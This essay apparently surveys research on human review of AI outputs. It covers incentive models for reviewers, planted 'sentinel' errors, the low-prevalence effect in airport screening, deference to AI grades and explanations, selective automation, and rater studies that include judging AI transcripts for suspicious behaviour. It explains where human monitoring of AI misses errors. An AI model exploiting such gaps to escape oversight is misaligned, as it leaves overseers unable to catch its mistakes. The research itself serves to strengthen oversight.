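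Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, a reviewer sees the AI's output and chooses how much effort e, from 0 to 1, to put into checking it. The burden of this effort on the reviewer, in time and tedium, is c(e), and each extra unit of effort adds at least as much burden as the last. Effort also determines the catch rate, now written q(e), which reaches 100 percent at full effort. A reviewer who makes no effort submits whatever the AI produced. The employer can observe whether outputs are correct, but not how hard the reviewer worked.

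Suppose the employer pays a reward R for each correct final output. An output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error, so the reviewer's expected gain per output is

R × [1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e)

If the AI is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who checks nothing still earns 99 percent of the possible rewards, so even perfect checking could add only the remaining 1 percent.

Yin and colleagues illustrate their results with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. With these formulas, a little more effort raises expected pay at the rate Rp and costs the reviewer at the rate e. The reviewer stops where the two are equal:

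e = R × p

The reviewer's cost of effort is measured in the same units as pay, and checking one output with full effort costs 0.5. For the reviewer to keep effort at 0.5 and catch half the errors, the payment R must be 5 when the error rate p is 10 percent and 50 when p is 1 percent. At 1 percent, the employer pays nearly 50 per output for effort that costs the reviewer 0.125.

If the employer leaves the reward at 5 while the AI improves, the model gives these results:

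| AI's error rate | Catch rate | Uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0 |
| 15% | 75% | 37.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 50 |
| 5% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 9.5 |

Each time the AI improves, reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. The number of uncaught errors rises at first, then falls once the AI makes so few errors that missing a larger share of them no longer raises the total. The turning point depends on the formulas and the reward, but the example shows that more errors can get through after an upgrade even if no reviewer is biased.

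Paying reviewers to keep up their effort is worthwhile only if errors do enough harm to justify the cost. When the error rate p is 10 percent, catching half the errors prevents 50 per 1,000 outputs and costs about 4,750 in rewards, or 95 per error. When p is 1 percent, it prevents 5 and costs about 49,750, or 9,950 per error. A manager willing to pay up to 1,000 to prevent an error should pay for this much checking when p is 10 percent, but not when it is 1 percent.

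The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose 1 percent of outputs are wrong, but all the errors fall in a tenth of the cases and reviewers can tell which tenth. The error rate among those cases is 10 percent, so a reward of 5 on them is enough to restore half effort. Modern systems tend to fail "rarely, but unpredictably," in the summary's words, which makes them harder to manage this way.

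### What the two theorems rule out

The first theorem covers linear schemes, in which each correct output adds a fixed amount to the reviewer's pay. If reviewers care only about their average earnings, then keeping their effort above some minimum requires

expected pay per output ≥ C × 1/p

where C is a constant that depends on the minimum effort. Random spot checks don't avoid this. An employer who checks one output in 20, and pays only for those, has to offer 20 times as much for each, and the AI will usually have been right on the checked outputs too.

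The second theorem covers every scheme that depends only on which outputs were correct, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons with other reviewers. For reviewers who care only about average earnings, the requirement becomes

expected pay per output ≥ C × log(1/p)

This still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but far more slowly. When p falls from 10 percent to 0.01 percent, 1/p grows a thousandfold and log(1/p) only fourfold.

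The proof of the second theorem assumes that one payment rule has to sustain effort at every possible error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can sometimes do better. In the same example with p at 1 percent, suppose the employer pays a bonus of about 82 for each batch of 100 outputs that contains no errors. A reviewer earns the bonus 61 percent of the time with half effort and 37 percent of the time with none. That difference is enough to make half effort the reviewer's best choice, and the average cost is about 0.50 per output instead of nearly 50.

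The batches would have to grow as errors became rarer, though, and the employer would need to check whether every output in a batch was correct. An employer who could do that easily would have little need for the reviewer. Even a reviewer who did exactly what the employer wanted would lose the bonus 39 percent of the time.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to catch errors that the employer has planted. Each task has a small probability ρ of being a "sentinel task", which contains a planted error, and the reviewer earns a bonus b for correcting it. Reviewers know how often the employer plants errors but not where, so they have to decide how carefully to check each task without knowing whether it is a sentinel.

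In the worked example, effort becomes

e = ρ × b

If 5 percent of tasks are sentinel tasks and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5 and the average bonus is 0.25 per output. Both figures are the same whether the AI's error rate, p, is 10 percent or 0.01 percent, because p isn't in the formula for effort.

This solves the problem of paying reviewers, but it can't make rare errors cheap to find. In 1,000 tasks, the employer pays about 250 in bonuses for planted errors, however rare real errors are. If p is 10 percent, the reviewer also catches about 47 real errors, so each costs about 5 in bonuses. If p is 1 percent, each real error caught costs about 53, and if p is 0.01 percent, more than 5,000.

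Planted errors also let the employer estimate the reviewers' catch rate, which ordinary records don't. If reviewers find 25 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate on errors of that kind is probably between about 36 and 64 percent. A system that is wrong once in 10,000 times would make 50 natural errors in about half a million outputs, and someone would still have to find the ones that the reviewers missed.

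The problem of keeping monitors attentive is older than AI. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract that gives a monitor reason to look even when looking takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor saw. A shop owner could do something similar by occasionally secretly taking money from the till and rewarding the person watching it for reporting the loss.

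Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on real survey and protein data, but with simulated reviewers who followed the formulas. The scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80 percent in one case and 70 percent in the other. It still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers responded to bonuses only 25 to 75 percent as strongly as the designer had assumed. So the scheme tolerates some errors in its assumptions about reviewers, but only a trial with people could show how real reviewers would respond.

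### What reviewers want and believe

In the models, reviewers do as little work as their pay allows. *Monitoring Motivation and Management* (2002), by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, calls such workers "rational cheaters" and tests the idea in a field experiment that varied how closely an employer monitored its staff. Some employees shirked more when monitoring weakened, but many did not, according to a summary from the Innovation Growth Lab. Those who shirked more tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring.

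That is a reason to doubt that reviewers will stop checking as soon as it no longer earns them money. It may also be a reason to plant errors carefully, since reviewers who feel that their employer is trying to trick them might lose some of the goodwill that kept them checking when it earned them nothing.

Even reviewers who care about the outcome will make less effort as errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer is so troubled by the harm an error would do that letting one through feels like losing 50. In the worked example, that reviewer makes half of full effort when p is 1 percent but only a twentieth when p is 0.1 percent, because each check is so unlikely to prevent anything. A reviewer who felt a duty to do each check properly, whatever it was likely to find, would not reduce their effort in this way.

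Liability can do more if pay can fall below zero, which Yin and colleagues rule out. If the reviewer gets a flat fee but pays a fine of 50 for each missed error, then with p at 1 percent the reviewer makes the same half effort as with a reward of 50 per correct output. The reviewer pays the fine only once in 200 outputs, so a fee of 0.375 per output covers the average fine and compensates for the effort.

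If p falls to 0.01 percent, the fine has to rise to 5,000, which is what the reviewer earns for about 13,000 outputs. Losing a professional licence might be a large enough penalty. That threat works only if someone can trace the error to the reviewer, and it also gives the reviewer a reason to reject anything doubtful, including good outputs.

The basic model also assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, workers choose between taking more care over each project and completing more projects. When workers judge the AI correctly, a more capable AI always improves the joint result. When they overrate it, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a more capable AI makes the joint result worse. When they underrate it, a more capable AI still improves the joint result, but more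 slowly.

The earlier example shows how large this effect could be. With a reward of 5 and an error rate of 15 percent that reviewers know, 37.5 errors per 1,000 get through. Suppose the employer brings in a system with an error rate of 10 percent, but it writes so fluently that reviewers think the rate is 2 percent. They cut their effort to 0.1, and 90 errors per 1,000 get through. A bonus for planted errors would help, because it depends on how often the employer plants them rather than on what reviewers believe about the AI.

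Beliefs may not control effort as tightly as these models imply, since Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed its wrong instructions.

In the worked example, effort shrinks smoothly as errors become rarer, but in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) it can stop abruptly. Workers in that paper choose between doing a task themselves, handing it to the AI and checking the result, or handing it over without checking. A tiny difference in checking skill can change which option a worker chooses. This requires no bias, because a worker who is poor at finding errors gains little from looking. A company could therefore give everyone the same system and pay and find that some reviewers check carefully while others have stopped. Paying more for caught errors may not be enough to get the second group to check if they lack the skill.

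### Why people miss rare targets

Even reviewers who want to catch every error have trouble when errors are rare. The clearest evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as a radiologist looking for a tumour or an airport screener looking for a gun. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that these tasks differ from older studies of vigilance, in which people watched for brief signals, because an X-ray stays on the screen until the person decides to move on. Most AI outputs do too, so in that respect this research is closer to AI review than the simulator experiments are.

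People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared half the time and 30 percent when they appeared 1 percent of the time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices. There were signs of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data, so the true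 shift may be smaller.

Demanding more evidence when weapons are rare can be reasonable. Suppose a screener sees an ambiguous shape that is ten times as common in bags with a weapon as in bags without one. The bag has a 91 percent chance of containing a weapon if half of all bags do, but only a 9 percent chance if 1 percent do. A screener who wants to be right as often as possible should report the bag in the first case and pass it in the second, although the shape looks the same. Passing it in the second case is a mistake only because missing a weapon is much worse than searching a bag needlessly, and people don't seem to allow for this enough.

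When targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) explains that repeatedly pressing the "nothing there" button can become a habit, so that people press it before they finish searching. Both effects could occur even in someone who is trying hard throughout.

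Paying people to catch rare targets seems to partly offset the low-prevalence effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal across targets than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

Other remedies have done worse. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

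Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered extra targets through a visual search task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10 percent of 250 ordinary trials, and in one condition the researchers mixed in 50 more trials that always contained it. With these added, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms. Scattering the extra trials worked about as well as presenting them in a burst.

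The students took part for course credit and earned nothing extra for each T, so planted targets can help without a bonus. In a later experiment, planted targets still improved detection when the students got no feedback on them, which suggests that the planted targets changed how often students expected to see a target. In practice, a planted error may therefore both give reviewers a financial reason to look and make them less sure that there is nothing to find.

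Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "nothing there" when they received feedback after every trial, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Telling people who review AI output, after each approval, that the output was fine might have the same effect. Feedback on planted errors is different because it reminds reviewers that errors do occur.

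### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have used planted errors for years. A threat image projection system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was fake. Many countries require such systems, and under EU rules many airports retrain screeners who catch too few planted images and require them to pass a test before they return to work.

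There is some evidence that this works. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. But performance data on the system are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much it improves the detection of real weapons.

Scores on planted images may also be a poor guide to performance on real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of planted images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, and the threats may have been much harder to spot in one of them. Still, a manager who saw only the 88 percent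 figure would have little idea that a 95 percent miss rate was possible.

One reason for such a gap is that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The sample deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, the researchers found that 34 percent showed a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those projected onto bags.

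Planted errors that reviewers can recognise are wasted, and they also reduce the effort reviewers put into other tasks. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with 50 planted errors and a bonus of 10, reviewers can recognise 17 of the 50 before they start checking, which is about the airport's 34 percent. They will collect the bonus on all 17. Only 33 planted errors remain among the 983 tasks that look ordinary, so the chance that any one of those tasks carries a bonus falls to 3.4 percent, and effort on them falls from 0.5 to 0.34.

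The employer would see reviewers catch 28 of the 50 planted errors, or 56 percent, and conclude that they were doing slightly better than planned, when they would be catching only 34 percent of real errors. Yin and colleagues accept that the incentive weakens when planted errors are imperfectly disguised, and say the incentive disappears only if reviewers can identify every planted error in advance. The example suggests that the employer's measurements could mislead well before then.

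### Which errors an employer can plant

Planted errors help most with errors that resemble them. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, 160 people looked for a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the real Ts, but no more of the Os. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the letter the researchers planted most often. They did not inspect more of the display after seeing planted targets.

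These were simple letters chosen to look as different as possible, and Becker and colleagues think planting a variety of weapons might help people notice weapons in general. But the result matches what happened with the engineering students, whose practice with one kind of failure didn't help them with another. If an employer plants only invented citations in a language model's reports, reviewers may get very good at finding those but miss a real study cited for a claim it doesn't support.

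To avoid artificial-looking errors, Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that the AI made and human reviewers corrected. This collection leaves out the errors that reviewers missed, so a catch rate measured with it will probably be too high. The collection also becomes outdated, because a new version of the system may no longer make the same mistakes and may make others that are harder to see.

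The right number of planted errors is uncertain too. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, planted errors made up between a sixth and a quarter of all trials, far more than the 5 percent in the worked example. A bonus can be raised to make up for planting fewer errors, but it isn't clear that a higher bonus would change how often reviewers expect to find an error as much as planting more errors would.

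Planted errors raise reviewers' expectations of finding an error, which can also make them reject more good work. Suppose 1 percent of outputs contain errors and planted errors raise the catch rate from 50 to 60 percent. Reviewers then catch one more error per 1,000 outputs. If they also start rejecting 3 percent of correct outputs instead of 1 percent, they reject about 20 more good ones. That could be worthwhile for catching a bomb but not for catching a mislabelled photograph. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase in rejections, but the letters in their study were easy to tell apart, while many AI errors are matters of judgment.

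An older alternative is to have a second person check the work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into the work did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. But Becker and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect, and the extra reader is expensive.

An intelligence agency could easily plant an omission by deleting an important item from a machine summary. But an analyst would need hours to read everything the summary didn't cite. If the agency allowed 20 minutes per summary, most analysts would miss the omission even if they were offered a bonus for finding it, so the test would mainly measure the effect of the time limit.

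## Professionals and fact-checkers correcting AI labels and recommendations

An analyst with 20 minutes and hundreds of unread messages has little chance of finding an omission, however hard they try. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave reviewers a much easier task in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one short piece of student work, a list marking its five answers right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10.

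The proposed grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved a 2. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the proposed grade came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had set it ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought an AI had set it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased that distance by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

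Teachers left much of the error uncorrected under either label. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points off, so an average gap of 1.38 means that nearly half the error remained even when the grade was attributed to a colleague. The gap was larger for the generous grade, at 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, though some teachers may just have been kind to a student who deserved a 2. Most of the remaining error therefore had little to do with AI. People tend to stay close to a number they have just been given, which psychologists call anchoring.

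### Why the teachers deferred

To explain why teachers deferred more to harsh AI grades, Goulas and colleagues asked them to rate the grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers attributed about 73 percent of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47 percent to perceived responsibility. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100 percent. They conclude that teachers let a harsh AI grade stand when they thought the AI was competent and accountable.

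This explanation is weak. The teachers rated the grader's ability after grading, so someone who had kept the 5 might have rated it highly to justify that choice, and the researchers describe the analysis as suggestive. The average ratings also count against the explanation. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even in the harsh case, though the difference was smaller there. If the AI label lowered their opinion of the grader, a high opinion is unlikely to explain why they deferred to it more.

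The experiment is better at ruling out explanations for the label's effect than at establishing one. The list of right and wrong answers made the fair grade easy to work out, so neither difficulty nor missing evidence can account for the effect. General enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain it either, because the teachers averaged −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5 when asked how willing they were to let AI grade. Like Skitka's students, they followed the machine despite expressing scepticism about it in a survey.

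The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, and small or absent among the others. The differences between these groups were uncertain, but they do not support the idea that staff who are comfortable with technology make better reviewers.

Because every grade was wrong, the experiment couldn't show whether teachers can tell good AI advice from bad. The same researchers have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell the difference.

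### Checking less and still overruling the AI

The experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) mixed good advice with bad. In its first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web before answering. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate answers also improved their chance of winning $20.

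The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so of the statements rated 70 percent likely to be true, about 70 percent were true. Participants knew this and had to answer questions that checked whether they had understood it.

GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time, and people who saw its estimates were right 73.5 percent of the time. When the estimate was 50 percent, the AI could only have guessed, but people were right 62 percent of the time. When the estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have done better to always accept the AI's answer.

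So participants gave the AI's confident estimates too little weight. Yet they put less work into statements with such estimates. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI's estimate was 50 percent.

People can trust an AI enough to search less and still wrongly overrule it, because a reviewer decides both how much evidence to gather and how much weight to give it, and can go wrong on each. Suppose the AI rates a statement 90 percent likely to be true, and a participant searches less than they would have without the AI and finds a web page that seems to contradict the statement. If such pages turn up twice as often for false statements as for true ones, the odds that the statement is true should fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which is still an 82 percent chance, so "true" remains the better answer. A participant who treats the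 page as 20 times as likely for a false statement will put the chance at 31 percent and reject good advice by answering "false".

The participants were overconfident in their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16 percent were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the participants' neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points.

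Professional radiologists in an earlier study gave less weight than the fact-checkers did to both their own evidence and the AI's. On a scale where 1 is the right weight for an independent source, the radiologists gave their own evidence 0.87 and the AI's 0.26, while the fact-checkers gave theirs 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

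These results make "deference" ambiguous. The fact-checkers deferred to the AI when deciding how hard to look, but deferred too little when they answered. Distrust of the AI explains so little of this under-deference that "algorithm aversion" isn't quite the right name for it. Telling the fact-checkers to be more sceptical of the AI might lead to more checking, but it might also lead to more confident rejections of correct answers.

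The reduced effort did little harm in this experiment. In a second stage with new participants, people who saw the AI's estimates spent 44.6 seconds on each statement, compared with 48.3 seconds for people who didn't. The quality of their own evidence hardly changed overall, although it fell somewhat for statements that the AI rated as very likely false. Seeing the estimates raised their accuracy from 68.9 to 72.3 percent.

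### Recruiters who did worse with better AI

In a 2022 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of varying quality and found a much larger drop in effort. According to Agarwal and colleagues, more precise advice cut the recruiters' effort by nearly 40 percent, and recruiters were more accurate overall with the less precise AI.

A better AI makes fewer errors to begin with, so overall performance gets worse only if people's performance falls a long way. The recruiter experiment is direct evidence that this can happen.

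The fact-checking experiment tested the same mechanism, though it wasn't a replication, and found it much weaker. People worked less when the AI's estimate was more informative but still got more answers right. They earned money for each correct answer and learned the truth after every statement, which may have kept them more alert than people are in jobs where mistakes take months to discover.

Another experiment suggests that people's reliance on AI rises only gradually as they see fewer errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents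 after five.

If the tool's record was a fair guide, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, but participants' bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected it to succeed less often than they had seen. The experiment also measured willingness to use the tool and didn't require anyone to catch its errors. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a modest improvement in an AI system will usually make people stop paying attention.

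### How an explanation can lower the catch rate

Developers often add explanations to AI recommendations to help people judge them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They had 228 people, 72 of them experts, screen 48 entries in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs. Screeners saw no AI advice, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, or a recommendation with written reasons. A panel of four experts provided the benchmark, so an "error" here is a disagreement with the panel and may not be a clear mistake.

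In Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, screeners who could see the AI's recommendation agreed with it about 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who couldn't. Bare recommendations brought screeners' decisions closer to the panel's. Adding reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI, particularly when it recommended rejection, but their decisions were no better than with bare recommendations.

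The reported benefit of explained advice has changed between versions of the research. In 2025, Lane and colleagues reported that people given AI recommendations, with or without written reasons, did better than people working alone. In the newer version, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The researchers now say that written reasons substantially increased the number of promising entries people turned down. They also say that the reasons suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation, so people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

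A language model produces its reasons by the same process as its recommendation, so its explanation of a wrong answer can be about as fluent as its explanation of a right one. If wrong answers come with equally convincing reasons, the reasons are no evidence of accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and a reader assumes that a convincing explanation is three times as likely to accompany a right recommendation as a wrong one. The reader will put the chance of error at under 4 percent, although it is still 10 percent, and will see less point in checking. Reading the explanation can also feel like checking, and it takes time the reader could have used to check the entry itself.

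An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), found that people followed recommendations on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when they came with reasons. On objective criteria, reasons made no significant difference, and people who clicked around more after the AI recommended failing an entry were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen reasons. Readers can check whether an application lacks a budget more easily than whether its idea is unoriginal, so they may accept a confident explanation about originality. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

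An explanation is more likely to help if it makes checking easier. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's summary of a passage by studying its explanation or by doing the reading task themselves. The two were about equally hard, and people simply accepted the AI's answer. For an analyst, a link to the exact sentence behind a claim would probably be more useful than a paragraph defending it, although neither would reveal a message the summary had left out.

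Giving people reasons on both sides may also reduce over-reliance on AI. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites fact-checking research in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they saw evidence for and against each claim. Other ways of reducing over-reliance often take more time or annoy users.

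People can override an AI more often without getting better results, so an employer can't judge reviewers just by counting overrides. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation if its explanation highlighted gender instead of words relevant to the task. They reasonably suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

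### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

If people do worse than the AI where it is confident and better where it is unsure, an employer could let the AI decide the confident cases and give people the rest, an approach called selective automation. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy let the AI decide whenever its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and gave people the remaining statements along with the estimate.

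In the second stage, this policy got 74.9 percent of statements right. The AI alone would have got 73.3 percent, and people who saw its estimates and decided every case got 72.3 percent. The policy also cut human work by more than half. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7 percent, when the individual estimates were hidden from people, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI rather than from having both work on the same statement.

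Selective automation should also make it easier and cheaper to keep reviewers alert, because errors make up a larger share of the cases they see.

Agarwal and colleagues used their participants' responses to project what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to the web. Their projections imply these numbers of wrong answers per 1,000 statements:

| Who decides | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
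|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 267 | 136 |
| People see the AI's estimate and decide everything | 259 | 170 |
| The AI decides confident cases and people decide the rest | 243 | 133 |

Having people decide every case removes 8 errors per 1,000 with GPT-4o but adds 34 with Sol, because people overrule more of Sol's right answers than its wrong ones. Even so, Sol leaves fewer errors after review than GPT-4o does. Under selective automation, the share of statements that go to people falls from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o to 13.9 percent with Sol, where their work removes only about 3 errors per 1,000.

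The projection assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol is probably more accurate than the table shows, because when the researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors, they found that the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

The weakness of selective automation is that nobody checks the cases in which the AI is confidently wrong. If people see only the uncertain cases, then

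catch rate = share of all errors that fall in the uncertain cases × share of those that people catch

Suppose a system makes 40 errors in 1,000 outputs, 25 of them in cases it marks as uncertain. If people review only those cases, they can catch at most 62.5 percent of the errors. In the projection for Sol, people misjudge roughly a third of the statements they receive, which accounts for about 45 to 50 of the 133 remaining errors. The other 80 to 90 are in statements that no person reviewed.

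If a system is well calibrated, about 5 percent of the statements it rates 95 percent likely to be true will be false, and an employer can decide whether that error rate is acceptable. But calibration describes how a system did on past cases. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o's scores against nearly 42,000 statements whose answers they already had, and few employers have records like that. They note that a designer can recalibrate if the cases change slowly. A sudden change is more dangerous. If an enemy found a new way to disguise military convoys as civilian ones, a system might label them all civilian with 95 percent confidence, and no analyst would see them.

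Many AI outputs come without a numerical estimate, and a confident tone can't replace one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality. A fact-checker who chose which passages to check by how unsure they sounded would probably have missed those quotations.

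MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool the organisation used in its own competition to estimate each application's chance of advancing and sort it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". The "Fail" group needs some human review too, because a wrongly rejected applicant leaves the process and the organisers may never discover the mistake.

An employer can look for errors the system made with high confidence by having people check a random sample of the automated cases, but this will often miss rare errors. If a reviewer checks 300 cases and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean 1,000 errors a day in a system that handles 100,000 confident cases daily. Reviewers would also have to stay alert through long runs of correct outputs, a difficulty that selective automation was supposed to remove.

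## Recruited raters checking a language model's answers

A reviewer who stays alert through a long run of correct outputs still has to recognise a wrong one. That is harder when the system can answer questions that the reviewer can't, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to handle. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) set up a version of this situation in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine sources, more than 420 paid raters, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

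Some questions tested specialist science, and others required raters to look up facts or read a long story. In three of the nine sets, raters read transcripts of an AI assistant at work and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. The raters had experience evaluating AI output but weren't specialists in the subjects. They could search the web, and at least three people answered each question.

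Most raters worked unassisted. On the questions where the model was least confident, a second group saw the model's two best answers with a short explanation of each. A third group got each question broken into subtasks and had to answer the subtasks the model was unsure about.

Xu and colleagues dropped one set because the model got 98 percent of it right. They used 40 percent of the remaining questions to tune their methods, and these are the results for the other 952:

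| Who decides | Share right | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted raters, by majority vote | 49.9% | 501 |
| The model alone | 68.9% | 311 |
| The best combination of the two | 69.3% | 307 |
| A perfect choice between the two | about 78% | about 222 |

The best combination kept the model's answer nearly every time and used the raters' answer when the model's confidence appeared low. It got about four more questions right out of 952, which is too few to distinguish from luck.

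The model was wrong and the raters right on only 8.9 percent of questions, so even someone who always knew which of them to believe would have corrected just 29 percent of the model's errors. The combination of model and raters achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain. The gain was small because the raters couldn't judge most of the answers that the model got wrong, and because the researchers had no reliable way to tell which answers needed judging.

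### Errors that raters couldn't recognise

On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, unassisted raters were right 28.4 percent of the time. Raters who saw the model's two best answers were right 38.3 percent of the time, just above the model's own 37.7 percent. When raters' answers were combined by majority vote, the gain was smaller, from 35.2 to 38.5 percent.

Most of this gain came from questions the model got right. On those, seeing its answers raised raters' accuracy by 17.4 points, from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, which was not statistically significant. An employer could get the gain on questions the model got right without raters, by accepting the model's answers.

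Raters adopted one of the model's suggestions 77 percent of the time when its answer was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it was not clearly automation bias. The model was right more often than an unassisted rater on these questions, so a rater who couldn't tell whether an answer was correct had good reason to accept it. Seeing the suggestions also didn't make raters less accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

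The unassisted raters provide better evidence that ability was the main problem. They never saw the model's answers, so they couldn't defer to them, yet they too were wrong on about 80 percent of the questions the model got wrong. Some may have been careless, although only four of the first 424 recruits failed the attention checks. They were also allowed to use other AI tools, which may have made some of the same mistakes.

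The 80 percent figure may overstate the problem, because raters had to give their own answer. People can often tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, so a reviewer who only had to reject bad answers might have done better.

Questions that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Unassisted raters were right more than twice as often on questions the model got right as on questions it got wrong. This fits the idea that reviewers face subtler errors as models improve, but Xu and colleagues tested only one model, so they couldn't observe that change.

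### Errors that nothing flagged

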